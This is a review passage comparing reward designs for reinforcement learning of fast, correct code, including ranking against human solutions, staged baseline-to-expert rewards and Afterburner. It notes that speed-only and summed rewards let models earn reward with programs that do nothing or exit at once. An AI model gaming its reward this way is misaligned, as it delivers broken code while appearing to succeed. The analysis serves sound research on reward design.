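Rewarding raw runtime on the original tests raised the top-30% score by only 0.6 points, because those tests finish so quickly that the reward mostly measured noise. On the large tests it raised the score a little more, but correctness was 3.8 points lower than with pass-or-fail training on the same tests.

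Ranking gave the best result, but a plain limit of 0.5 seconds did almost as well. The differences of 1.9 and 1.6 points are about as large as the chance differences between two single runs. A 2-second limit did much worse. Human solutions average a third of a second on these tests, so 2 seconds is about six times the average and 0.5 seconds only one and a half times. Contest judges deliberately set generous limits for correct programs, but limits that generous give a model little reason to write faster code.

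Limits taken from human percentiles on each test did worst. Chambon and colleagues stopped those runs at 5,000 steps because too many groups had no successful attempt. At that point, 31.0% to 35.5% of the programs were correct, compared with 40.9% to 42.9% for other speed rewards.

They picked the best settings on the same 302 problems they report, which probably flatters the winners slightly. But the ranking reward also came out well ahead of pass-or-fail training on two larger models:

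| Model | Reward | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original tests, pass or fail | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| | Large tests, pass or fail | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| | Average rank in the top 30% | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| CWM 32B | Original tests, pass or fail | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| | Large tests, pass or fail | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| | Average rank in the top 30% | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

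Chambon and colleagues describe correctness as preserved, which holds for all three models when compared with training on the original tests. But compared with pass-or-fail training on the large tests, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 4.3 points lower on correctness, which is more than the usual noise. Some of the correct programs it lost may have been slow ones that a contest would reject anyway.

A graded version of the ranking reward gave every correct program some reward and faster ones more, in steps. With it, 59.6% of the model's programs were correct and 36.3% were also in the faster half. For this model, grading restored almost all of the lost correctness but lowered the share of programs that were both correct and in the faster half by about 3 points.

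On LiveCodeBench, correctness fell for all three models, by 2.5 to 3.6 points compared with training on the original tests and by 1.3 to 2.8 points compared with pass-or-fail training on the large tests. Chambon and colleagues point out that LiveCodeBench gives no credit for speed here, because this check has no time limit, and that the uncertainty is around 4 points. Still, the drops in all three models suggest a small but real loss of correctness.

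The speed gains on LiveCodeBench were less even. For each problem, Chambon and colleagues compared the median-speed passing program from 20 attempts by each model. Excluding ties, CWM 32B trained with the ranking reward was faster than the version trained on the original tests in 82.9% of comparisons, while the version given pass-or-fail training on the large tests was faster in 69.3%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the ranking reward added almost nothing, with 72.9% against 72.5% for pass-or-fail training on the large tests.

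### Which forms of reward failed

A trainer who measures both correctness and speed still has to combine them. Chambon and colleagues tried several combinations on the 7B model with the ranking method.

| How the reward combines correctness and speed | Correct | Fastest 50% | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and speed | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
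| Sum of the two | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Correct earns 0 to 1 by speed, wrong earns −1 | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correct earns 0.5 to 1 by speed, wrong earns −1 | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |
| All or nothing: correct and in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Rewarding speed alone destroyed the model's ability to write correct programs, presumably because a program that does nothing runs fastest. Adding a speed reward to a correctness reward causes a milder form of the same problem. If each is worth half a point, a wrong program that exits immediately earns as much as a correct but slow one. The problem mattered less for the stronger CWM 32B, where the combined reward came within 2 points of the all-or-nothing reward on correctness and matched it on speed.

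Rewarding only correct programs, on a sliding scale, protected correctness but taught the model less about speed. When correct programs earn between 0.5 and 1, one at the 10th percentile earns 0.95 and one at the 50th earns 0.75. That 0.2 difference is small next to the gap of at least 1.5 points between any correct program and a wrong one, so training mostly pushes toward correctness. Chambon and colleagues add that a sliding scale passes timing noise into the reward, while a stepped scale filters out some of it.

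The all-or-nothing reward gives a correct program in the slower 70% the same −1 as a wrong one. So the best way to reward speed in these experiments was still pass or fail, but with a stricter standard for passing.

The higher bar makes success rarer. Early in training, 40% to 50% of the groups can have identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. Chambon and colleagues responded by sampling more attempts per problem and using larger batches. The larger batches raised the top-30% score by up to 60% in relative terms. The researchers also dropped attempts more than 30 training steps old, partly because the timing service might have changed since.

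Ranking also needs many timed human solutions for every problem, and their speeds must differ. When Chambon and colleagues trained instead on problems where human times were too similar, the top-30% score fell by 43.5% in relative terms.

### What the faster programs do differently

A model's programs can become faster because it chooses better algorithms or because it reads input more efficiently. To find out which, Chambon and colleagues compared CWM 32B trained with a ranking reward against the version trained only for correctness. They compared each model's fastest passing program out of 20 on each problem. The two programs differed in speed on 224 problems, and the speed-trained model's was faster on 200 of them.

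They then had another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, classify the differences, which worked for 174 pairs. The speed-trained model's code was faster because of its input and output handling in 47% of these pairs, small savings such as tighter loop bounds or fewer temporary lists in 34%, and a better complexity class in 13%. When they compared the fastest human solutions with the same correctness-only model, the human code won through a better complexity class in 22% of pairs.

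These shares are rough. The classifier picked the faster program correctly only 68% of the time, and the pairs it couldn't classify may contain more algorithmic changes, since faster input reading is easy to spot. Chambon and colleagues checked its labels by hand and found that its judgments about complexity class were right in 94.8% of cases.

Only the 13% bears directly on the problem of brute force earning reward. Contest limits are designed to ignore most savings in input reading and loop bounds. Speed rewards don't distinguish those savings from a better algorithm, so a model will learn whichever is easier.

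### Rewarding progress from a baseline to an expert

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, measure speed against two reference programs instead of a crowd of human solutions. Each task comes with a slow baseline and a fast expert version, and the prompt includes the baseline's code for the model to improve. These are therefore optimization exercises and not contest problems. They cover C, C++, Go, Java, Python and CUDA, a language for graphics processors. If T_b, T_r and T_c are the running times of the baseline, the expert reference and the model's program, a correct program closes this share of the gap:

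(T_b − T_c) ÷ (T_b − T_r), held between 0 and 1

The reward is this share, plus 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. Every correct program earns at least 0.15. Failed programs earn small amounts according to how far they got. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert version 2, the rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
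| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct, 11 seconds | 0.15 |
| Correct, 6 seconds | 0.66 |
| Correct, 2 seconds | 1.26 |

The small rewards for failures let the model learn even when correct programs are rare. Before training, Qwen3-32B solved 11.1% of the test tasks. At that rate, even if all tasks were equally hard, 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct program, and the model would learn nothing from those groups if only correct programs earned a reward.

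Jing and colleagues trained the model on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306. With a reward for correctness only, it solved 153, but 56 of those programs (36.6%) were no faster than the baseline. With the staged reward it solved 167, of which 25 (15.0%) were no faster. A model rewarded only for correctness loses nothing by returning the baseline almost unchanged, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4, a stronger model without this training, solved far more tasks, and 19.2% of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline.

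The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in correctness. The model trained with the staged reward solved 34 tasks that the model trained only on correctness missed, and it missed 20 that the other solved, a difference that could be chance. It wrote a faster-than-baseline program on 58 tasks where the correctness-only model did not, and the totals imply that the reverse happened on only 13. But many of the test tasks are variants of one another, in families of up to 19, so the 306 results are not independent.

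Jing and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. The model solved 54.6% of the tasks with the full reward, 40.5% without the baseline bonus, 39.9% without the expert bonus and 39.5% without the rewards for failures. They say these results "cannot establish component necessity". That seems right, because three different removals had almost the same effect and all three runs did worse than correctness-only training, which suggests that something besides the missing part affected the results. With a reward based on runtime alone, the model solved 37.9%.

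Jing and colleagues also compared the trained model with the original on EffiBench-X, a benchmark of efficient code in several languages. On problems that both solved, the trained model's code ran 3.9% faster on average. They call this transfer modest and do not claim statistical significance.

### More fast programs and more slow ones

In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to improve a program over several rounds. In each round, the model receives its current program with the measured time or memory use and writes a new version.

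The reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. Turning a failing program into a passing one earns 1 for correctness, and leaving it failing earns −0.5. The efficiency score depends on the relative saving and reaches at most 0.76. As written, the formula lets incorrect programs earn this score too. With equal weights, replacing a failing program with another failing one that exits at once earns about 0.26 for correctness and efficiency combined, while replacing it with a correct program that takes twice as long earns about 0.24.

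Du and colleagues compared the trained model after eight rounds with the untrained one on 300 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises:

| Outcome, by running time | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 72.00% | 38.33% |
| Passed, slower than every human solution | 0.33% | 7.33% |
| Passed, within the human range | 27.00% | 46.33% |
| Passed, faster than every human solution | 0.67% | 8.00% |

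The share of problems where the model's program was slower than every human solution rose from 1 in 300 to 22 in 300. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model exploring more unusual programs, some of which are very fast and others very slow. Chambon and colleagues cite the rise as a weakness of the method but don't mention that failures fell by almost half.

The increase in passing programs explains only part of the rise, because even among passing programs, the share slower than every human solution grew from about 1% to 12%. Some of these probably solve problems that the untrained model failed, and a slow solution is better than none. Training the same model on correctness alone would have shown how much the speed term contributed, but Du and colleagues don't include such a run in the comparison.
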